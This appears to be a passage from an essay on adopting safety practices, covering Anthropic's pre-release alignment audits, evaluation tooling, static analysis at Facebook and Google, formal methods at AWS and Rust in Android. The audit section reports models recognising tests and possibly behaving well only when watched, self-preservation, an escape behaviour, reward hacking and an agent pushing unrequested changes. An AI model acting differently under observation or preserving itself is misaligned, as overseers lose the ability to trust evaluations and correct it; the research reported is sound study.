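That problem appeared four months later in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, the automated audit had grown to more than 600 investigations of each model, and Sonnet 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was less than half that of the previous best model. But in about 13% of the audit's transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 might have scored well partly because it behaves well when it thinks it is being watched.

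Researchers examined the model's internal activations because it might recognise tests without mentioning them, and discarding the transcripts in which it did mention a test would miss those cases. Anthropic believes this was the first such audit of a frontier model before release. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Several of the features (patterns of activations) that strengthened most on the alignment tests were associated with fake or fictional content.

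The researchers then tried to suppress the model's recognition of tests by steering, which means adding or subtracting a chosen pattern while the model runs. Some of the patterns came from the sparse autoencoder. Others came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". If *h* stands for the model's internal values, the steps are

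*v* = *h*(fictional) − *h*(real), then *h*′ = *h* − *c* × *v*,

where the researchers set the strength *c* by trial and error. If it is too low nothing changes, and if it is too high the model produces gibberish.

The unmodified Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 scenarios that tempted it to. With steering, it misbehaved in at most 8% or 9% of them, and in 5% or fewer for most patterns. Steering with ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so merely disturbing the model did not cause the effect. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

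The smaller effects are weak evidence, since a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios. The results also varied with the test. In scenarios about financial crime, the model did not misbehave at any steering strength the researchers tried. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning in ways that would not occur in ordinary use.

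The assessment gives no sign that the internal audit delayed Anthropic's release of Sonnet 4.5. The audit had more influence on the tests. Anthropic called the model's suspicion that it was being tested an urgent sign that the test scenarios needed to be more realistic. The company had already started filtering out implausible scenarios, and the model's scores for test awareness would have been about 25% higher without this filtering.

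Nanda used this case to explain a change of direction in his team at Google DeepMind. Interpretability researchers had long hoped to reverse-engineer models almost completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that they should instead start from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then find a proxy task, which is a measurable problem in today's models that resembles the goal. For example, stopping Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests is a proxy task for stopping future models from doing so. His team still lets researchers follow their curiosity, but aims to check after two weeks whether they have found anything that improves performance on an objective task.

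Proxy tasks had already changed his view of sparse autoencoders. His team spent the first half of 2024 improving measures of how well the technique reconstructed a model's internal values, and he thinks the team learned little from this. When the researchers instead asked what the technique was useful for, they found that it was quite good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Linear probes and simple steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

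In Nanda's account of Sonnet 4.5, ambitious reverse engineering was useless and subtracting the difference between two prompts worked, but the model's system card shows a less clear contrast. Patterns from the sparse autoencoder also increased misbehaviour, and in longer conversations the two patterns with the broadest effects were one from the autoencoder and one from a pair of sentences. The autoencoder had also helped to identify the problem, which fits Nanda's finding that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery. The strongest argument for sentence pairs is that anyone with access to a model's internal values can try one in minutes, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs its own training run.

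### The assessments of 2026

When Anthropic released Opus 4 alongside a less capable model, its alignment assessment concentrated on Opus 4. By early 2026 it was assessing cheaper models too. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, covered sabotage, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Anthropic also included an alignment assessment in the system card for the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6.

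The section had grown to about 90 pages by April 2026, when Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the first half, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned by a significant margin and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it rarely does. *Section 4b* reports that the second half still included analyses of the model's internal values, a method introduced with Sonnet 4.5. It also covered a newer concern, that a Claude model acting as judge might favour text it believed another Claude had written. Mythos Preview's bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, although the smaller Haiku 4.5 had shown measurable favouritism. This matters because the audits often use Claude models as judges.

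Test awareness persisted despite more testing. In its summer card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. It was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but worse than the company's more capable recent models, and it was slightly more likely than its predecessor to obey harmful system prompts. Anthropic documented these weaknesses and released the model. It published another card with Claude Opus 5 in July, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed at length in *Claude Opus 5* on his AI blog.

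### Inspect and Petri

A laboratory that builds its own audit has to maintain the software, and its results are hard to compare with anyone else's. Two open-source tools reduce both problems.

Inspect, which AISI released in 2024, runs tests of language models. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model will help write fraudulent emails. The team supplies a dataset of requests, each with a note on what a good answer would do. Code called a solver sends each request to the model and, if the test needs tools, lets the model use them in a sealed-off environment. A scorer checks each answer against the note, or uses another model to do so. Inspect saves every message and score in a log that the team can examine. To test a competitor's model, the team changes the model name and reruns the same code.

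In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool built on Inspect that lets outside researchers run automated audits. To test how a model responds to fraud, a researcher could write one sentence asking an auditor model to play a manager who gradually reveals that a marketing campaign is a scam. The auditor holds the conversation with the target model, and a judge model then assesses the transcript. The researcher writes no dialogue and can choose models from different companies for the three roles.

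Anthropic reported results from a pre-release version of the auditing tool in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acted as auditors and judges, using 111 seed instructions. Including rivals' models reduced the risk that Claude models would favour one another. Sonnet 4.5 was rated the least risky model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic noted that this version could not yet filter out unrealistic scenarios, which might affect the results by about 5%, so the small lead means little.

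AISI built on the same early version for its own tests of Sonnet 4.5, and found that the model acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. The institute still had to design scenarios and validate its judge, but it didn't have to write the auditing software from scratch. Inspect has spread in a similar way. Apollo Research adopted it, as did METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and that previously maintained its own system.

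The Petri comparison used four auditor models and five judge models. If every auditor used every instruction and every judge scored every conversation, each target model took part in 444 conversations and received 2,220 sets of scores. People could not conduct and score that many conversations in the weeks before a launch. Automation saves the most time for small organisations, which can work on the scenarios instead.

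Sharing tools has drawbacks too. If every laboratory uses the same tool, they may all miss the same faults. Published tests can also end up in the training data for later models, much as Anthropic's research on deceptive AI ended up in the data for Opus 4.

### Whether precedent binds

Anthropic has kept its alignment assessment through more than a year of releases, although it had some grounds for skipping it. Its policy required comprehensive dangerous-capability tests only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them, a rule Anthropic cited when it released Claude Opus 4.1. To meet that threshold, a model needed a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not meet it, but its alignment assessment was still longer than Opus 4's.

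Written promises have been less durable. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy used the word "commit" freely and that later versions replaced much of this with weaker language. He approves, because research changes and a company can end up bound to a bad idea. An unwritten practice may last longer because people can change it without abolishing it. But Anthropic also benefits from the assessments, which let it advertise each model as better aligned than the last. A bad assessment just before an important launch would be a harder test of the practice.

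A long assessment can also become less useful without getting shorter, so page counts can't show whether an assessment process still works. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to get the right answer for Opus 5.

The precedent has had less influence at other companies. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief report on Gemini 3 Pro, which mentioned tests without giving their results. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Shah defended Google's approach. He sees the report as a record that the company has formally judged a model safe, and thinks details that others can check belong in research papers. One cybersecurity test was still under development, and publishing its results would have required a section in Google's next report explaining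 why the new results weren't comparable.

Shah's example shows how precedent can discourage openness. Once a company has published a result, readers expect it to publish the same kind of result next time, so a cautious company may prefer not to publish at all. Wiblin pointed out that it looks convenient for a company to consider a test good enough to clear a model but not good enough to publish.

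OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, wanted such comparisons to become a regular part of system cards, and the results from Petri partly achieved this. Companies are more likely to keep up a practice if somebody notices when they stop. Shah's favourite example of such scrutiny is AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of companies' safety practices, which he said one person ran perhaps half-time.

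### Tests tied to release dates

Shah objects that mandatory tests before release favour whatever runs quickly. He told 80,000 Hours that evaluators can ask for more time, but the company won't give them an unlimited amount. He also thinks that if the danger is a misaligned model, release is the wrong moment to worry about. Such a model could do more harm inside the company, where it has wider permissions, and employees start using it there before the public does.

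The Sonnet 4.5 assessment gives his view some support. AISI received an early version on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model. The institute called its work preliminary, and Anthropic acknowledged giving both outside evaluators fairly short notice. With Opus 4, the escape behaviour was discovered too late to train it away.

Under Shah's alternative, an earlier model's result stays valid for as long as the safety margin lasts:

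*t* = (danger level − alarm level) / rate of progress.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and evaluators set their warning threshold at 70. If scores rise by 5 points a month, a result just below the threshold remains valid for two months. If AI systems speed up AI research and scores rise by 15 points a month, it remains valid for only about 20 days. Shah expects capabilities would still rise smoothly relative to the computing power and labour used to develop them, but accepts that progress could become much faster in calendar time. Evaluators would then need to lower the threshold or test more often. Anthropic's rule about "notably more capable" models similarly lets one round of tests cover several releases.

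Opus 4 shows why Shah makes an exception for a model's propensities. A single missing dataset contributed to the model's dangerous obedience, which a test of the previous model would not have revealed.

A company can also reduce the time pressure by testing earlier. Anthropic ran many of its tests on successive versions of Sonnet 4.5 during training. While employees used those versions for ordinary programming, an automated monitor reviewed about 10% of the model's actions, which addresses Shah's point about internal use. It found rare security lapses, such as the model pushing a change to an internal system without being asked, but no attempts to hide them. This monitoring can continue after launch, so it has no fixed deadline.

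Outside evaluators can't easily work this way, because they usually depend on the company for access and receive it late. Shah favours giving them enough access and time to learn how a company works, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to allow. An evaluator who already knows the systems could start before a release candidate exists, and would have a better chance than the fourth team in the auditing experiment.

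## Program analysis at Facebook, Google and Amazon

Developers can do little with a test result that arrives just before a release. Software companies ran into this problem long before alignment audits, when they tried to get programmers to use static analysis. A static analyser examines a program's source code without running it. It might follow a value through many files and warn that an app will crash if the value is missing. An analyser can check cases that nobody thought to test, but it also tends to warn about problems that never occur.

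Facebook, Google and Amazon have published accounts of how such methods came into daily use. People who built or promoted the tools wrote these accounts, none of which has a control group. The writers are frank about failures, though, and two of the companies tried the same method in more than one place.

### The same analysis in two places

Infer is Facebook's analyser for its mobile apps and some of its server software. It began as academic research, and in 2013 Facebook bought the start-up that was developing it. At first, the Infer team ran it every night on all of Facebook's Android code. Team members read the list of warnings and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought best able to fix them. The team had worked hard on accuracy and believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. The developers fixed almost none of the issues, according to *Scaling Static Analyses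 at Facebook* (2019).

The team then ran Infer on each change programmers submitted for review, and posted its warnings as comments alongside those of human reviewers. Developers fixed over 70% of the issues, although the analysis and its false positive rate had not changed. Peter O'Hearn, one of the researchers behind Infer, dates the comparison to 2014 in his talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*. Facebook separately reported a fix rate of around 80% over some months.

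Facebook's developers were less surprised than the Infer team, and offered two explanations. A warning about old code interrupts whatever a programmer is doing, and she has to remember how that code works before she can judge the warning. During review she already has the code in mind and expects comments on it. With the overnight list, the Infer team also had to guess who should handle each issue, and the person who caused it might have left the company. A comment on a new change usually reaches the right person. OpenAI's researchers later chose code review for their automated reviewer for similar reasons.

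Moving the warnings into code review also took engineering work, because they had to arrive before the review finished. Analysing a whole app could take Infer more than an hour, and the team wanted results within 15 to 20 minutes. To meet that target, Infer summarises what each procedure (a named block of code) can do and uses the summary wherever other code calls that procedure. When a programmer changes one procedure, Infer doesn't have to analyse all the others again. It also compares its warnings with those for the previous version and normally reports only the new ones.

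The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of warnings concerned different bugs. Old code has already been through testing, review and use, so its remaining bugs tend to matter less. Google's engineers call this the survivor effect in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). They surveyed developers who had met the same problems at different times. Developers thought 74% of the issues flagged while they were compiling new code were real problems, compared with 21% of those in code they had already submitted. Colleagues can also see the comments in a review, so an author may fix an issue to avoid explaining why she ignored it.

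Facebook could have separated these causes by holding back a random half of the warnings until the next morning, but the Infer team describes no such trial. If developers fixed more issues mainly because the bugs were new, other companies would gain much less from moving warnings about old code into their review tools.

### Specialists and deadlines

Facebook's security engineers do want a list of alarms, because searching existing code for weaknesses is part of their job. A second analyser, Zoncolan, gives them every alarm it raises. It looks for ways an attacker's data could reach a sensitive operation, such as deleting an account, and can check more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes.

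The Zoncolan team started with the security engineers' list of severe past incidents and asked how static analysis could have caught each one. Most could no longer happen, because a safer language or framework now prevented them. Nearly all the rest involved untrusted data, so the team built its tool to catch those.

A new Zoncolan check goes to the security engineers first. They investigate its alarms and report the false ones, and the Zoncolan team refines the check. If it becomes accurate enough, it starts running on new code changes and sends its alarms to an on-call security engineer. Only the most reliable checks comment directly to programmers. An AI company could introduce a noisy monitor in the same way, with the safety team reading the alerts until they were good enough to send to anyone else.

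About a third of Zoncolan's categories of check had progressed to running on new code changes. Over six months, these checks prevented 211 severe bugs, while Zoncolan found 122 in existing code. Facebook credits the tool with 43.3% of the severe security bugs the company detected, more than manual reviews or reports from outsiders.

The Infer team's next success, RacerD, depended on another team's deadline. RacerD looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same moment and at least one of them changes it. The researchers had worked on it for ten months, hoping to prove that code contained no races, and planned to launch in another year. Then they were contacted by the engineers responsible for News Feed on Android, who were about to make the app do several things at once. Hundreds of classes (units of code) had been written on the assumption that it would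 do only one thing at a time, and they might start to fail.

The researchers gave up on proof and quickly built a simpler tool, RacerD, that raised few false alarms and did not miss too many races in that team's code. Developers made more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. They acted on only about half of RacerD's warnings, well below the rate for Infer's earlier checks, but said they appreciated the reports because races are so hard to debug. One Android engineer said the News Feed project "would not have been tenable" without Infer. Users got the smoother scrolling that the News Feed team had wanted.

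### Three failures at Google

Google's first attempts used FindBugs, an analyser for Java programs from the University of Maryland. In 2006 a small team began running it nightly over Google's whole codebase and showing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard because it was outside their usual routine and they had trouble telling new issues from old ones.

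The team then sorted through the warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the important ones. In May 2009 Google held a company-wide "Fixit" week, in which hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of those but fixed only 16%. The event gave engineers time and a reason to look, so interruptions can't fully explain the low number of fixes. Many of the bugs were real but not worth fixing, which supports the idea that Facebook's old bugs also mattered less than its new ones.

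The third attempt put FindBugs into code review, as Facebook later did with Infer, and it failed too. False alarms made developers lose trust in the tool. Each developer could also filter the comments, so two people working on the same code might see different warnings, and one could fix a problem while the other kept introducing it. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) adds that results often arrived late or were out of date. Google dropped the integration in 2011 when it replaced its review tool. By 2014 only 35 developers were running FindBugs themselves, and 20 of them ran it only once that year.

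A good position in the workflow therefore wasn't enough. It ensured that people saw the warnings, and FindBugs used up their patience.

### Tricorder and the price of trust

Tricorder, the system that replaced these efforts, also shows warnings in code review. Its designers count a warning as an "effective false positive" if a developer sees it and chooses not to act on it, whether or not the analyser was right.

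A Google book chapter on static analysis describes a check that warns programmers who use `contains` on a table of keys and values. The command searches the values, but many programmers mean to search the keys. A programmer who did mean to search the values has made no mistake, but may still switch to the clearer name `containsValue`. In that case the warning is wrong but still useful, so it isn't an effective false positive. Another check, on a text-formatting function, gave correct warnings that developers thought were wrong. About once a week, one complained that the check had miscounted the placeholders. The developers had assumed that the function accepted more kinds of placeholder than it did. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

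A check can appear in Tricorder only if developers would feel that at least 90% of its warnings point to an actual issue. Caitlin Sadowski, who led the writing of both papers on Tricorder, chose this figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but it matches the limit other companies use. Each warning has a "Not useful" button, which also opens a bug report to the people responsible for the check. A reviewer can click "Please fix" instead, and an author can often apply a suggested repair with one click. Sadowski and colleagues calculate

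not-useful rate = *N* / (*N* + *P* + *A*),

where *N* is the number of "Not useful" clicks, *P* the number of "Please fix" clicks and *A* the number of repairs applied. At 10% a check goes on probation, and above 25% the Tricorder team may switch it off at once. By 2018 the team was describing 10% as the point at which it disables a check until its owners have improved it. It rarely had to do so permanently. In early 2018 Tricorder received about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day, 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and 3,000 applied repairs, which makes a rate of 250/8,250, or 3%.

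The rate measures annoyance well but effective false positives poorly, because it leaves out warnings that developers silently ignore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers see 1,000 warnings from one check. They click "Please fix" on 95, click "Not useful" on 5, and do nothing about the other 900. The not-useful rate is 5%, which is within the limit, yet 90.5% of the warnings were effective false positives by Google's definition. The rate can also overstate effective false positives, because many developers fix an issue in their own editor without clicking anything. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

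The threat to switch off a check gave its owners a strong incentive to maintain it. One check, which looked for errors in documentation, started on probation, and its developer got the rate below 10%. In 2014 a bug raised the rate sharply, and the developer used the click records to trace the cause and released a fix about nine weeks later. The rule also protected the other checks, since a bad check in a shared tool can damage trust that other teams earned.

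Sharing the tool also let a very small group support many analysers. In 2015 two or three people maintained Tricorder. By January 2018 it had 146 analysers, 125 of them from other teams, who often wrote a check after struggling with a bug in their own code. These teams already wanted the check, and with Tricorder they didn't have to build a system to deliver it.

Developers at Google ignored compiler warnings, so the company turned its most reliable checks into compiler errors, which stopped the offending code from building. Such a check must have essentially no false positives, and its owners must first remove every existing instance of the problem. Google's managers generally did not order anyone to use static analysis, but developers could not opt out of a compiler error. For Java, a team called Error Prone made this acceptable by doing the cleanup itself. It ran each new check across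 the codebase, generated repairs automatically and sent each project's owners a small change to approve before it turned the error on. In a survey of developers who had received these repairs, 57% were happy about them, 41% were neutral and 2% complained of busywork.

Google's analyses earned this trust but missed some bugs. In 2018 nearly all the widely used ones were simple checks for known patterns. Google's engineers judged that tracing problems across many procedures would require a huge investment and raise too many false alarms, and they still had plenty of simple checks left to write. Facebook invested in deeper analysis. Over half the fixes its engineers examined for missing values, data races and security issues involved more than one procedure, so an analyser that looked at procedures one at a time would have missed those bugs. A 10% limit on annoyance doesn't account for missed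 bugs. Facebook's security engineers accepted more false alarms because a missed bug could expose users' private data.

Accuracy is still the difficulty in 2026. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names false positives as a main reason why developers abandon static analysers. It cites work in which language models filtered out most false positives, though some of those filters risk discarding real vulnerabilities. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, formerly Facebook, used AI to write tests intended to fail if a new change contained a bug. The researchers analysed 22,126 tests, used rules and language models to remove false alarms, and reported 41 suspected bugs to engineers. The engineers confirmed 8, of which 4 would have caused serious failures.

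Engineers confirmed only about a fifth of the reports, and Google would have switched off a check with that record. But Meta's engineers looked at roughly ten reports for each serious failure they prevented, which is worthwhile if a report takes half an hour to check and a failure affects millions of users. Developers can't see how much harm a missed bug would do when they decide whether a comment is annoying.

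### Checking designs at Amazon

Code can correctly implement a bad design, and an analyser that checks only the code may miss the flaw. This worried engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. Its services keep copies of customers' data on many machines, which have to agree with one another even when some fail.

Engineers use model checking to look for mistakes in the design itself. An engineer writes a short, precise description of the steps each machine can take and every failure that might occur, such as a crash or a lost message. She also states what must always be true, for instance that the system never loses data it has confirmed storing. A program called a model checker then explores every state the described system can reach. If a state breaks one of these rules, the checker prints the steps that led to it.

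Suppose two machines each add a deposit to the same bank balance by reading the balance, then writing back the balance plus the deposit. These four steps can happen in six orders. In four of those orders, both machines read the old balance before either has written, so one deposit is lost. With ten steps on each machine, there are 184,756 possible orders. No designer can think through them all, and a test on real machines tries only the orders that happen to occur.

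*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes how Chris Newcombe, an engineer at AWS, came to use formal methods, a family of mathematical techniques that includes model checking. He was unhappy with the bugs that kept turning up in systems he had designed or reviewed, but he hadn't considered formal methods because he shared the common view that they worked only on tiny problems. He changed his mind when he read that a researcher had used one to find serious bugs in Chord, a well-known distributed system from MIT. He tried the language used in that work, then settled on TLA+, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, which could describe more complicated systems. His colleagues were too busy to take it up.

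The opportunity to use TLA+ came with DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012. The engineer who had designed its system for copying data had already tested it heavily and written informal proofs that it worked. He then learned TLA+ and described the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose customers' data after a sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and long tests had all missed the bug, and the engineer was convinced that more of them would not have found it. The checker later found two other serious bugs.

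This evidence was persuasive because any engineer who knew the system could follow the 35 steps and see the data disappear, then see the checker find no such path in the corrected design. Facebook's analysts had a similar advantage, because the company records crashes and severe incidents and can tell which bugs do the most damage. Safety researchers who want protection against a deceptive AI system usually have neither a record of past disasters nor a sequence of steps that would lead to one. They have to rely on objectives planted in models and on invented scenarios, which a sceptical manager can more easily dismiss.

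### From one service to seven teams

Newcombe and his colleagues now had a result to show the rest of the company, in a presentation they called "Debugging Designs". They described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" (pseudo-code is an informal sketch of a program). At first they avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", and did not mention what TLA stands for, because engineers associated these terms with impractical mathematics. The description was accurate and connected TLA+ with work engineers already did.

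A team from S3, Amazon's storage service, asked for help immediately after the talk. It had been thinking of writing its own program to try every possible execution of a new network algorithm, which is what a model checker does, though the team didn't know the term. TLA+ revealed two subtle bugs. Managers then recommended the method to other S3 teams, and the engineer who had done the work taught them, although she was new to it. By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside engineers' time for it in their annual plans. The managers' support came after the first results, but it probably helped the method spread further.

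One of those engineers ran something close to a test of the method on an algorithm with a known bug that had passed several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. He spent two weeks learning TLA+ and describing the algorithm in it, and the checker found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the repair his team had designed and reviewed would not work. He already knew about the bug, which may have influenced his description, but nobody had known that the repair was faulty. In another case, two engineers independently described the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same critical bug.

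The early users of TLA+ at Amazon overestimated how easily other engineers would learn it. In 2015 they reported that engineers at every level, from beginners up, had learned it and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their own time. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), Marc Brooker, one of those early users, and Desai wrote that many engineers outside the first teams had struggled with it. Engineers who teach themselves a mathematical language in their own time are a poor guide to how their colleagues will do. Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), a programme manager at AWS, wrote that AWS had used TLA+ on dozens of projects over more than ten years. This is a solid record, but it suggests that teams kept TLA+ for their hardest problems.

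AWS responded by changing the tool, and since 2019 it has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages. This is close to how they already think of their own services. S3 engineers used P when they changed the service so that anyone reading a file would always get the latest version, and it helped them remove several design mistakes early.

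Changing languages did not solve the problem engineers raised most often, which was how to know that the finished code matched the design. In 2015 the answer was that they didn't know. In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which checks whether the events in a running system's logs are ones the design allows. It can catch a mismatch only if the mismatch appears in the logs, but it lets engineers reuse a description of the design that they have already written.

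### Proofs that made code faster

Teams kept using these methods to speed up their systems as well as to prevent bugs. Engineers who look after customers' data are naturally cautious and leave a slow design alone if they aren't sure a faster one is safe. A model checker lets them try the faster design and find out whether it is safe.

Aurora, another Amazon database, needed two network round trips to commit a transaction across several machines. Describing the procedure in P and TLA+ helped engineers reduce this to 1.5 without losing any safety property, which cuts the network delay by a quarter if each trip takes equally long. In another project, AWS engineers rewrote code for RSA, a widely used encryption method, to suit one of the company's own processors. The rewrite allowed the code to handle up to 94% more operations in the same time. Because mistakes in encryption code are dangerous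 and hard to spot, the engineers used a program called a theorem prover to prove that the faster version was correct. Unlike testing, such a proof covers every possible input, provided that the mathematical description matches the real processor.

Brooker and Desai don't compare teams that used formal methods with similar teams that didn't, so it's unclear how many of the improvements would have happened anyway. Still, a manager who cares only about speed and running costs now has a reason to pay for the same description that protects customers' data. AI safety methods rarely offer product teams a similar benefit, although RLHF did.

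Formal methods also miss some kinds of failure. In 2015 the AWS engineers had no practical way to predict a collapse in which one slow server causes customers' software to repeat its requests, and the extra load slows the server further. The service becomes useless even though every step follows the design. By 2025 they were using simulations to study such failures, but described the tools as expensive and still at an early stage.

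Brooker and Desai think the main obstacles to wider use are the time it takes to learn the tools and the expertise they demand. Universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning. Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to help by drafting the descriptions, but an engineer would still have to judge whether a draft captured everything important about the real system. The 2015 article called this a special skill that takes practice.

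## Rust in Android and in the Linux kernel

Analysers and model checkers look for mistakes that programmers have already made, whereas a programming language can make certain mistakes impossible if programmers agree to use it. Rust is such a language, and engineers have brought it into both Android, Google's operating system for phones, and the Linux kernel, which controls the hardware underneath Android and most servers. Thousands of people from competing companies develop the kernel together. By 2025 Google's engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android. Early that year, Linux developers were arguing about whether one of them could keep Rust away from his part of the kernel.

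### The bugs that Rust prevents

C and C++, the usual languages for this kind of software, let a program read and write memory with few checks. Suppose a phone sets aside 1,000 bytes for a thumbnail, and an attacker sends an image that unpacks to 1,200. If the programmer forgot to compare the two sizes, the program writes the last 200 bytes over whatever follows in memory. If that includes data that determines which instructions run next, the attacker can take control of the program. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Another common memory-safety bug is use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory but later uses it anyway, when it may hold something else.

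Google fixed a buffer overflow in Android's code for preview images in November 2026. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the bug could let attackers take over a phone without the owner tapping anything. It also reports that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix, so preventing a bug before release is much more valuable than patching it later.

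In Rust, every piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner no longer exists. Other parts of the program can borrow the data. The compiler rejects the program if a borrower might outlast the data, or if one part might change the data while another is using it. These rules prevent use-after-free bugs and data races. To prevent overflows, Rust checks each position against the buffer's length while the program runs. In Rust, the thumbnail program would stop with an error and the attack would fail.

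Some code has to break these rules, for instance to control hardware or call a function in C. Programmers mark this code "unsafe" and have to check it themselves, and Rust's guarantees hold only if the code is correct. Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes in logic, such as an app that checks the wrong permission.

### Why Google left the old code alone

Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new work around 2019, because memory-safety bugs were becoming more expensive to manage. Android 12 added support for Rust in 2021. Google never planned to convert all its C and C++ code, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer*.

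Google (2024) explained the reasoning on its security blog. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people find and fix the older ones over time. If a vulnerability lasts λ years on average, the share that remains after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/λ).

Google's simulation of a codebase like Android's uses an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years. After five years, e^(−5/2.5) = 13.5% of the original vulnerabilities remain, so a new line of code is about 7.4 times as likely to contain one as a five-year-old line. A broader study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce the ratio to 3.4. Writing a new component in Rust therefore prevents three to seven times as many vulnerabilities as rewriting a five-year-old component of the same size. The rewrite is also extra work, because the new component has to be written anyway.

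The argument depends on how long vulnerabilities stay in code, which researchers can measure only for known ones. Old code may contain others that nobody has looked hard enough for. The preview-image bug was in a file with a 2017 copyright notice, though it is unclear when the bug appeared. AI tools are now finding many bugs in existing programs, and Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) notes that Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 bugs in June 2026. If many of these turn out to be old, Google will have a better reason to rewrite the parts of Android most exposed to attack.

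So far the results fit Google's prediction. Memory-safety bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. In November 2025 the share was below 20% for the first time, Google reported in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

The memory-safety share can fall just because other kinds of vulnerability become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024, a year for which Google had projected 36. Together with the percentages, these numbers imply that Android's other vulnerabilities rose from roughly 70 to 114. People were evidently still looking for bugs but found far fewer memory-safety ones.

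Rust accounts for only part of the decline, which also reflects new code in Java and Kotlin, the memory-safe languages Google uses for much of Android. Google was also making its remaining C and C++ code safer during the same years, and it thinks this may explain why the results were better than its simulation predicted.

### What Google had to build first

Rust was a new component for the first engineers who used it. Android's build system needed support for compiling it. New Rust code also had to exchange data with millions of lines of C++, so Google developed tools, including Crubit and autocxx, that help connect the two languages. Google also gave the Rust Foundation $1 million, partly to improve these connections, and wrote a training course, Comprehensive Rust. Neither of Google's posts gives the engineering time this work took.

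Despite the investment, Google's engineers added very little Rust to Android from 2020 to 2022, compared with C++. In Android 13, released in 2022, about 21% of new code in C, C++ and Rust was in Rust, according to Google (2022). Engineers did not add Rust and C++ in similar volumes until 2024. By then, a team that wanted to write its next component in Rust had existing tools and experienced colleagues to rely on, so the change was small.

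Google still needs its older defences alongside Rust. In 2025 its engineers found a buffer overflow in the unsafe part of CrabbyAVIF, a Rust program that reads images. They caught it before a public release. Android's memory allocator would also have prevented attackers from exploiting it, because it places protected gaps around large blocks of memory. Google is now adding a section on unsafe code to its Rust course.

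That was the only potential memory-safety vulnerability Google had found in about 5 million lines of Rust, a rate of 0.2 per million lines. Its historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One bug is a tiny sample, but five more would raise the Rust rate only to 1.2. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its bugs. However, Google's average time to find a bug is 2.5 years, so they would already have found about half of those in two-year-old code. Neither the small sample nor the age of the code could account for a difference this large.

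### Whether developers gained from the language

Google adopted Rust for security, and Vander Stoep calls its effect on ordinary development the biggest surprise. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. Engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. A rollback can delay other teams and require an investigation, so these results give even managers with no interest in security a reason to favour Rust. The first adopters had to decide without this evidence, years before anyone could collect it.

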